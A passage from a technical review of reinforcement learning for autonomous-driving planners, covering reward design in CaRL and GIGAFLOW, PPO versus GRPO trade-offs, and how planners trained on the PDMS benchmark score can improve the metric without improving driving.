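| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

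With Roach's reward and the larger mini-batch, the car stayed still on many routes. A stationary car loses reward for speed but not for position or direction. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps makes the updates smoother, so PPO gets stuck more easily in a local optimum. They didn't test this explanation.

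When each reward is used at its better setting, CaRL leads by only 4 points, which is within the spread between runs. Changing PPO's other settings helped more. Roach's score rose from 22 to 33 when Jaeger and colleagues switched to settings that other researchers had used for Atari games. The new reward is useful mainly because it works with large mini-batches, which let a developer collect data from many simulators at once.

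With 10 million steps and mini-batches of 1,024, the final design scored 31. With 300 million steps and mini-batches of 16,384, it scored 64, after a week of training on eight GPUs. The score of 31 is below the 38 in the table because Jaeger and colleagues had changed the policy's input. A wider view shows fast cars earlier, and the map now marks the route only at intersections, so the car chooses its own lane. At the smaller scale, this change reduced crashes but led to more wrong turns, and it lowered the score by 10 points overall. The experiment increased the data and the mini-batch size together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also didn't test Roach's reward with 300 million steps.

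| Planner | Type | Driving score | Route completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Lite | Rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

PDM-Lite leads partly because it reads the type of each upcoming dangerous scenario from the simulator and applies rules written for that type. All five planners receive the exact positions of other road users, so the results don't measure how well they would drive from camera images. CaRL was also tested in the same towns where it trained.

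In nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 when the other cars followed a recording and 90.6 when they reacted to it. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, scored 92.8 and 92.1. The best earlier learned planner scored 89.6 and 82.7.

The nuPlan version of the reward needed an extra term. Each simulation lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finishes its route early can earn no more reward for progress. Policies trained on the plain reward rushed ahead at the expense of avoiding collisions. Jaeger and colleagues added a constant bonus for every step the car survives, and these bonuses make up 60 of the 100 available points.

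They also trained a version with twice as much data and a different reward, which adds progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. It scored 93.9 and 93.1 in the two kinds of traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed in both. The paper's best result therefore came from a weighted sum, the kind of reward that CaRL was meant to replace. In CARLA the same reward made driving worse, because a parked car gets the maximum score for speed, comfort and time to collision. In nuPlan the car starts at the human driver's speed, and recorded traffic may run into it if it stops, so PPO is less likely to converge on standing still.

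### Crashing still beats parking

Jaeger and colleagues' reward fails Knox and colleagues' crash-or-park test because it scores crashing halfway above staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues don't run the test, but the result follows from their formula. Without the discount and the soft penalties, a car that arrives gets 100, one that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49, and one that stays parked gets 0. On a one-kilometre route, the crash penalty of 1 equals the reward for ten metres of progress, so driving returns more than parking if the car covers more than ten metres between crashes. For LeTS-Drive, the strictest reward in Knox and colleagues' audit, that distance was about a kilometre.

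Jaeger and colleagues keep the crash penalty small so that a car that is just learning doesn't lose points by starting to drive. To discourage crashes, they rely on ending the drive, so a car that crashes halfway misses the other 50 points. This makes a perfect drive the best outcome, and if the car can always avoid crashing, the size of the penalty hardly matters. Knox and colleagues want the penalty to be right for cases where some risk remains and the car has to decide how much to accept.

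The discount makes this worse. CaRL's reward has no term for time, and Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount to make the car drive faster. They use $\gamma = 0.99$ with ten decisions a second. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, the car earns about 0.046 points per step on a one-kilometre route, so all its future driving is worth only about 4.6 points after discounting.

Suppose the car earns nothing until it is past the van. Pulling out and getting past after five seconds is worth 2.8 points, waiting and getting past after twelve is worth 1.4, and a crash after three seconds is worth −0.7. Pulling out has a higher value than waiting if the risk of a crash is below about 40%. If the pass is close enough to trigger the time-to-collision penalty, the driving ahead earns half as much and the acceptable risk drops to about 1%. But with a wait of fifteen seconds instead of twelve, the acceptable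 risk would be 18%.

The survival bonus in nuPlan happens to fix the simpler fault, where crashing halfway earns more than staying parked. Without discounting, a parked car gets 60 and a car that crashes halfway gets about 50. But attempting the drive still has a higher expected return than parking unless about four in five attempts end in such a crash.

### Billions of kilometres of self-play

In self-play, copies of the policy also control the other road users. The traffic improves as the policy does, and every car in the scene produces training data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such effort, from Apple. Apple's simulator, GIGAFLOW, generates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight GPUs. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in training without any human data.

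*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that the policy then achieved the best results on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives the distance between collisions or road departures as more than 3 million km. Together, these figures imply an average speed of about 20 km/h.

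GIGAFLOW is evidence that training with a critic can work at scale, but it doesn't use a single simple reward. It varies the weights on the parts of the reward during training and gives the policy those weights as input. This resembles Surmann and colleagues' adjustable car, but in GIGAFLOW the varied weights also fill the road with drivers who have different priorities. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that the designer no longer has to settle on one set of weights but must choose the range that training draws from. As Jaeger and colleagues note, somebody must also pick the weights for the finished car.

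GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic with about a trillion samples, while the version of CaRL tuned for nuPlan scored 93.1 with a billion. The difference in sample counts is exaggerated because GIGAFLOW counts each road user at each step as a separate sample. Its simulator is also so much faster than CaRL's that Jaeger and colleagues estimate the two needed similar computing resources.

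A policy trained only among copies of itself may not drive well among other cars. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests PPO policies trained for up to 100 billion steps on one of two rewards. The simple reward covers reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the complex one adds terms such as comfort and lane alignment. The paper compares at-fault collisions among copies of the policy with those among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead. It finds a gap between the two, which is wider with the complex reward. According to the paper, GIGAFLOW's varied weights close such gaps, but more training alone doesn't.

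Human drivers may be even harder to predict. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that only maximise reward may behave in ways that people don't expect and can't coordinate with. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW trained on artificial maps, and *SHRED* (2026) adds that GIGAFLOW's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all move according to the same equations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tried to reproduce the approach with another simulator and several changes to the training, but its policies did not perform as well.

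The variety of training maps seems to matter as much as the distance driven. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that self-play policies driving among IDM cars had an at-fault collision rate of 42.8% after training on 10 maps, 5.8% after 1,000 and 3.8% after 50,000. A little human driving data helped when maps were scarce. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of it cut the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, though adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%.

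### An expert in the reward

In *CarPlanner*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues also train with PPO and a critic, but they reward the planner for staying close to the recorded human driver. At each point of the plan, the reward is minus the distance to the human driver's recorded position, with a penalty of 1 for a collision and another for leaving the road.

On a set of 261 nuPlan scenes, CarPlanner scored 94.1 against recorded traffic, and PDM-Closed scored 90.1. In reactive traffic, which was not part of its training, CarPlanner scored 91.1 and PDM-Closed 91.6. When Zhang and colleagues removed the distance to the human driver from the reward, CarPlanner's score against recorded traffic fell to 31.8. The remaining penalties did not encourage movement, so the car mostly stayed still. With the distance term alone, the score was 90.4.

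Most of this performance doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The same planner reached 93.4 when Zhang and colleagues trained it purely by imitation. While driving, both versions use handwritten scores for safety, progress and comfort to help choose among several plans.

CarPlanner also does little to test whether a critic can predict distant rewards. Its discount is 0.1, so a reward two steps away is weighted at 1%, and the critic has to predict little beyond the next point of the plan. The reward compares every point with the human's path, so the policy gets immediate feedback and doesn't need to account for distant rewards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the policy may never find a better solution than the human's.

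### PPO against GRPO

Measuring the critic's contribution requires a comparison in which little else changes, and no such comparison is available for these systems. Two studies made such comparisons on other tasks.

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, used five standard control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid walk. PPO with a critic clearly beat GRPO and every other critic-free version on four of them. The exception was the pole, a short task on which PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse.

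HalfCheetah, a running robot, was the hardest case for the critic-free methods, and none of them learned the task without discounting. Its attempts never end early, so a bad one doesn't stand out as it does when a robot falls over and stops collecting reward. By this reasoning, a reward like CaRL's, which ends the drive after a crash, should suit critic-free training better than one that lets the car keep driving.

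However, the study tested GRPO under conditions that put it at a disadvantage. De Oliveira and colleagues grouped attempts that began in different states, so some scored higher only because they had an easier start. In driving, GRPO normally compares plans for the same scene. The mixed groups may also explain why groups of 8 worked better than larger ones.

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) started each group from the same state and did more than 1,200 training runs with different batch sizes (the number of complete attempts used for each update).

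They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ measures how closely its average update points along the true policy gradient, with 1 for exactly the right direction. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how widely individual estimates scatter around that average. For a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected match with the true direction is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A critic reduces noise, but its mistakes can bias the direction of the average update. Larger batches reduce the noise but not this bias. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 attempts per batch, PPO has the higher match, at 0.57 to GRPO's 0.30. The two are equal at 1,500 attempts, and by 10,000 GRPO has the higher match, at 0.95 to PPO's 0.80.

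The parameter $\lambda$ of generalised advantage estimation controls how much PPO relies on the critic, and therefore how far the updates tilt. Wei and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ to the length of the task. For 200 steps, they used 0.95 (heavy reliance), 0.99 (medium) and 0.997 (light). In the table, "GRPO from 256" means that GRPO led at every tested batch size from 256 upwards. "Tie from 256" means that PPO no longer led from 256 upwards and the two were level at the largest batch size. "PPO" means that PPO still led at the largest batch size.

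| Task | Heavy reliance on the critic | Medium | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO |
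| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tie from 256 | PPO | PPO |
| Maths problems (language model) | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Command-line tasks (language model) | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

Longer tasks need larger batches before GRPO catches up, because a single score covers more actions. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 at 5 steps to 4,032 at 200 steps. The control tasks used the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the known problem with that division doesn't explain the result.

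PPO did just as well when it used the critic only as a baseline, without substituting the critic's predictions for later rewards. At every batch size in the control tasks, this version scored within 0.004 of the one that relied lightly on those predictions. A developer who distrusts the critic's predictions can therefore raise $\lambda$ to 1 before removing the critic.

Whether the critic was worth using depended on the number of attempts. On the command-line tasks, PPO, which uses a critic, performed as well with 128 attempts per batch as GRPO, which has no critic, did with 512. PPO used 91 GPU-hours and GRPO used 342. At 2,048 attempts, the two methods performed equally well, and GRPO used 18–29% less computing.

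Wei and colleagues gave their critics information that the policy lacked, such as the answer to the maths problem. A driving simulator could give the critic data indicating whether the oncoming driver is distracted. Jaeger and colleagues tried a milder version, giving the critic the remaining length of the route and the time left before the drive would end. The driving score went from 42 to 41, so this information didn't help.

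### Choosing a method

Wei and colleagues' thresholds don't apply directly to driving, partly because the two papers count batches differently. CaRL collects 65,536 steps for each round of updates, but a one-kilometre route takes about 2,200 steps at its average speed, so the batch amounts to only about 30 complete drives. Each drive is also about eleven times as long as the longest control task. The small number of drives and their length should both favour PPO.

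The guide below combines that reasoning with the driving results.

| Situation | Where to start | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy outputs a few seconds of driving as one plan, and a program can score many plans for the same scene | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, with varied plans in each group | Driving tests of critic-free variants against each other |
| The policy makes hundreds of decisions before the outcome is known | PPO | CaRL and GIGAFLOW for PPO in driving, and control tasks for its advantage over GRPO |
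| Each update can use only a few dozen drives | PPO | Control and language tasks |
| Each update can use thousands of short attempts | Either, or GRPO if the critic is costly | Control and language tasks |
| The simulator can't return to the same starting point cheaply | PPO | How the two methods work |

Replaying a scene from the same starting point is impossible on a real road and can be slow in a simulator. The official code for the CARLA benchmark can take up to a minute to reset, so sixteen attempts at one scene on a single simulator could require sixteen minutes of resets. Jaeger and colleagues had to rewrite that code before they could train at scale. Benchmarks built on short recordings restart more easily, and a planner scored by PDMS needs to make only one decision per scene.

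CaRL and GIGAFLOW could train for so many steps because their networks are small and receive a simple description of the scene instead of camera images. Jaeger and colleagues think that a billion steps with camera images might be feasible, since some indoor-navigation simulators have reached the required speed of roughly 1,000 steps per second. At GIGAFLOW's rate of over a million steps per second, training a vision network might take as much computing as pretraining a large language model. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls direct reinforcement learning from images prohibitively inefficient for large driving models. It instead uses a self-play version of DAgger, in which the policy learns to copy an expert in the situations that its own driving leads to.

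The advice on batch size is the least certain for driving. A direct test would train the same planner once with PPO and once with GRPO, using the same reactive scenes, reward and number of simulated steps, and vary the batch size, the length of the drive and how often crashes happen. Wei and colleagues kept every score between 0 and 1, but a realistic collision penalty would add far more noise to both methods.

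## Judging the trained policy

Developers who train a planner on PDMS often report its PDMS as the main evidence that it drives well. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses PDMS to construct the reward and to evaluate the planner. *Driving on Registers* (2026) trains with the benchmark's weights. Chen and colleagues chose EMPlan's reward weights with PDMS in mind and then graded the planner on PDMS.

The test scenes differ from the training scenes, so a high score shows that the planner has learned to satisfy the rules in new places. It isn't evidence that the rules describe good driving, because any fault in the formula affects both the training and the grade.

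*EvaDrive* (Jiao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a planner that scores 94.9, just above the human drivers' 94.8.

| Component | Human drivers | EvaDrive, conservative setting | EvaDrive, aggressive setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No at-fault collision | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Drivable area | 100.0 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Time to collision | 100.0 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
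| Comfort | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| PDMS | 94.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |

EvaDrive did worse than the human drivers on all three safety terms but made up for it with a higher progress score. In the aggressive setting, it left the drivable area in about 1.5% of scenes, which the human drivers never did. Its progress score was 3.4 points higher in that setting than in the conservative one. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 12 in PDMS, so that gain accounts for the whole 1.4-point rise in PDMS.

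### What each test can reveal

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAVSIM version 1 | Whether a single four-second plan breaks the benchmark's rules | Whether the car could recover from a mistake, or how other drivers would respond |
| NAVSIM version 2 | Also whether the policy plans well from a different position that it might have reached | Whether the policy would correct a bad plan while driving it |
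| Bench2Drive | Whether small errors build up, and whether the car can deal with traffic that reacts | Whether the car could cope with real camera images and real drivers |

Suppose a plan ends with the car alongside the van and an oncoming car still some way off. Version 1 of NAVSIM stops there. Version 2 can start a second plan from a similar position, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that the policy never revises a plan in either version. In Bench2Drive, the car has to get out of the position it drove into.

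Bench2Drive's driving score needs careful reading too. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*). A car that finished every route but hit one vehicle on each would score 60, even though its success rate, which counts only routes without any infraction, would be zero. *Comfortably Stuck* found that Bench2Drive's comfort score depends mostly on implementation details and on how the software divides a drive into segments.

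### Three policies on two benchmarks

Yang and colleagues collected published results for post-trained policies. Only three of the policies in their table have both a PDMS and a driving score.

| Policy | PDMS | Driving score | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 64.96 | 40.45% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.02 | 30.62% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.84 | 57.73% |

The original EvaDrive and DriveDPO papers give the same figures. EvaDrive scores 5.8 points higher than AutoVLA on NAVSIM but 13.9 points lower on Bench2Drive. According to the component scores in *ExploreVLA* (2026), AutoVLA beats EvaDrive on only one part of PDMS, time to collision.

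This doesn't show that training on PDMS made EvaDrive worse in closed loop. AutoVLA is built on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, while the other two use ResNet-34, a much smaller image network. The training data also differ. Shang and colleagues trained DriveDPO on recordings of real driving for NAVSIM and on CARLA recordings for Bench2Drive, so DriveDPO's two scores come from different networks.

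PDMS also appears to predict closed-loop driving fairly well. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and driving score across eight other planners, where 1 would mean that both put the planners in the same order. Some of these planners had learned partly from rule-based scores. The distance between a plan and the recorded path was a much worse predictor, with no reliable relationship to driving score among seven planners.

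Adding EvaDrive, DriveDPO and AutoVLA to the eight planners lowers the correlation to about 0.63. Removing only EvaDrive raises it to 0.79, so the correlation depends heavily on that one planner.

One of the eight, SafeDrive, had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but ranked fifth on driving score. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because the version of the driving score they used reports slow driving separately, and two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM got higher driving scores.

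### The same planner before and after

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. They tested planners whose developers had released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, running both versions in the same scenes. ReCogDrive and NoRD were trained on PDMS. Qwen-Drive was trained on a similar score with different weights, plus a reward for staying close to the recorded path.

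The closed-loop columns below show the PDMS of the path the car drove while replanning every half-second. All scores are out of 100.

| Planner | PDMS, ordinary scenes | Lane keeping, ordinary scenes | EPDMS, hard scenes | Closed loop with a controller | Closed loop with exact playback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 27.8 → 27.0 | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
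| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 26.3 → 25.5 | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 30.3 → 30.6 | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 17.8 → 25.7 | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

PDMS rose for all four. On the hard scenes, the changes for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive were too small to distinguish from chance, and only NoRD clearly improved.

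Some of what got worse has no effect on PDMS. Both ReCogDrive planners, for example, obeyed the direction of traffic less often after training. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical on every scored term, but one plan in each pair drove the wrong way. The wrong-way plans went an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, yet their scores differed from the others by only about 0.002 points out of 100.

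Jerkiness in a plan can also have little effect on the score because NAVSIM scores the path a simulated car takes when a controller steers it along the plan. That path is usually smoother than the plan itself. Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans of another planner, DiffusionDrive v2, enough to remove at least 70% of the jitter in the plans' direction, and the average PDMS changed by less than one point.

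The two closed-loop columns differ because of the same controller. With exact playback, the simulator moves the car to the position planned for half a second later. After reinforcement learning, all four planners did better with the controller, but three did much worse with playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

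In an earlier playback test, 83% of the plans Qwen-Drive produced after reinforcement learning had the car slowing down during the plan's second half-second. But each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the previous plan had predicted for the same moment, so the car could keep speeding up even though every plan showed it slowing down. A test that scores one plan at a time would not detect this.

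The controller is probably closer to a real car, which can't jump to a planned position. The playback results still show that an improvement can depend on the software that carries out the plan.

NoRD improved in every column. It had more room to improve because it started from a lower score. It also builds plans from a fixed set of movements taken from human driving, which may keep it from producing the strangest plans. Training on PDMS can therefore improve driving in ways that PDMS doesn't measure, but a higher PDMS isn't enough to show those improvements.

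### When the top scores bunch together

Of the 21 post-trained policies with a PDMS in Yang and colleagues' table, 18 score between 89 and 92. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports 95.5 for its own planner and 95.3 for the next best planner that works from sensor data. Both score higher than the human drivers.

The way developers report a result can change the score by as much as that whole range. AutoVLA scores 89.1 when it produces one plan. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also lists a score of 92.1 for AutoVLA when it produces six plans and an oracle picks the best. A car on the road would have no such oracle. *CLOVER* (2026) reports an EPDMS of 90.4 or 87.2 for its own planner, depending on the version of the benchmark's scoring code.

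Navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, separates planners more clearly. It uses EPDMS and both stages of version 2.

| Policy | PDMS, ordinary scenes | EPDMS, navhard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAR-VLA | 91.1 | 35.0 |
| EponaV2 | 90.4 | 52.0 |
| SpanVLA | 90.3 | 40.1 |

EponaV2 and SpanVLA are 0.1 points apart in ordinary scenes and 11.9 apart on navhard. *CAR-VLA* (2026) reports 79.3 for the first stage and 43.5 for the second, where the policy plans from artificial camera views. A low second-stage score could mean that the policy recovers badly from unusual positions or that it handles artificial images poorly. The three results come from different papers, which may have used different versions of the scoring code.

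### How to check an improvement

A developer can work through the following checks with the versions from before and after training.

1. Report every component, and give measurements such as peak jerk alongside any pass-or-fail term. It is a bad sign if the total rises while a safety term falls. Progress can also mislead, because a plan that fails a safety gate gets zero for progress. NoRD's progress score rose because more of its plans passed the gates, but the plans that passed made hardly any more progress than before.

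2. Keep at least one score out of training, and don't use it to decide which version to keep. If the trained score rises and this one stays flat or falls, the policy has probably learned the formula. Between versions 1 and 2 of DiffusionDrive, PDMS rose by 2.9 points, while EPDMS rose by 0.3, which could be chance. EPDMS shares most of its terms with PDMS, so a less similar score would make a stronger check. *S2Planner* (2026) adds that NAVSIM version 1 has no standard validation set. Developers have to make one from the training data, with no drive appearing in both parts, or they may end up choosing a version by its test score.

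3. Test in closed loop, with traffic that reacts and more than one way of carrying out the plan. The warning sign is a gain that disappears or reverses. *Driving on Registers* took a model trained for NAVSIM and tested it in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, without retraining it. This avoids comparing two different networks. Developers should also state the exact scoring rules, since one planner in Wang and colleagues' study scores 73.9 on Bench2Drive, but 65.9 if slow driving counts against it.

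4. Test on hard scenes that come from a different source than the training scenes. If only the ordinary scenes improve, the policy may have become better at what was already easy. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), policies trained in recorded traffic crashed in 21% of recorded scenes and in 37% of scenes where an adversary controlled other traffic. Training against that adversary cut these rates to 16% and 29%. It also reduced crashes against three other kinds of adversary, which is better evidence that the policies hadn't merely learned to beat one opponent.

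5. Repeat the training and the test with several random seeds. An improvement no larger than the spread between runs may be luck. The adversarial study used five seeds for each of six training algorithms. Three training runs of CLOVER differed by less than 0.02 PDMS points, but Wang and colleagues put the variation in Bench2Drive's driving score at about 5 points for the same model. A gain of half a point on NAVSIM can therefore be repeatable without mattering on the road, while a gain of three points on Bench2Drive could be chance.

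6. Ask people to compare the two versions' driving without telling them which is which. The training has failed if they prefer the old version, however much the score rose. Zhu and colleagues show a plan that visibly weaves from side to side and scores 97.9, while the human driver's path in the same scene scores 87.8. The comparison should include ordinary scenes as well as those where the developer expects a disagreement, which DriveCritic's test pairs did not.

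### Tests on real vehicles

A few developers have tested their planners outside simulation. Yang and colleagues list road tests of HDP and real-vehicle tests of RAD-2 and DriveAnchor. For Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA model, they cite a delay of 99 milliseconds between input and output. A car travelling at 16 metres per second covers about 1.6 metres in that time. DriveAnchor's network runs in 2.06 milliseconds, but this figure may exclude steps that are included in the 99 milliseconds.

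Yang and colleagues conclude that the real-world results are hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measurements all differ. Measuring the delay also doesn't show whether the car makes safe decisions, but a long delay can make a good plan useless, and PDMS doesn't account for that. CAR-VLA takes about 1.5 seconds to produce a plan in its fastest mode and 3.5 seconds in its slowest. At 16 metres per second, the car would travel about 55 metres during the longer delay, and most of a four-second plan would be out of date before the car could use it.

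A road test would have to be very long to measure rare crashes. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per million kilometres, a developer would need about 3 million kilometres of driving without a crash. A shorter test can still show whether the software runs fast enough and reveal recurring driving faults.

Companies have also published results from their own simulations, as Apple did for GIGAFLOW. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 report from Waymo, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a predictable relationship as one family of models received more data and computing. The relationship did not hold across different families of models. A company could therefore use open-loop error to compare successive versions of its own planner with little computing, but not to compare its planner with a competitor's. The relationship may also stop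 holding once the company trains the planner directly on the open-loop score.
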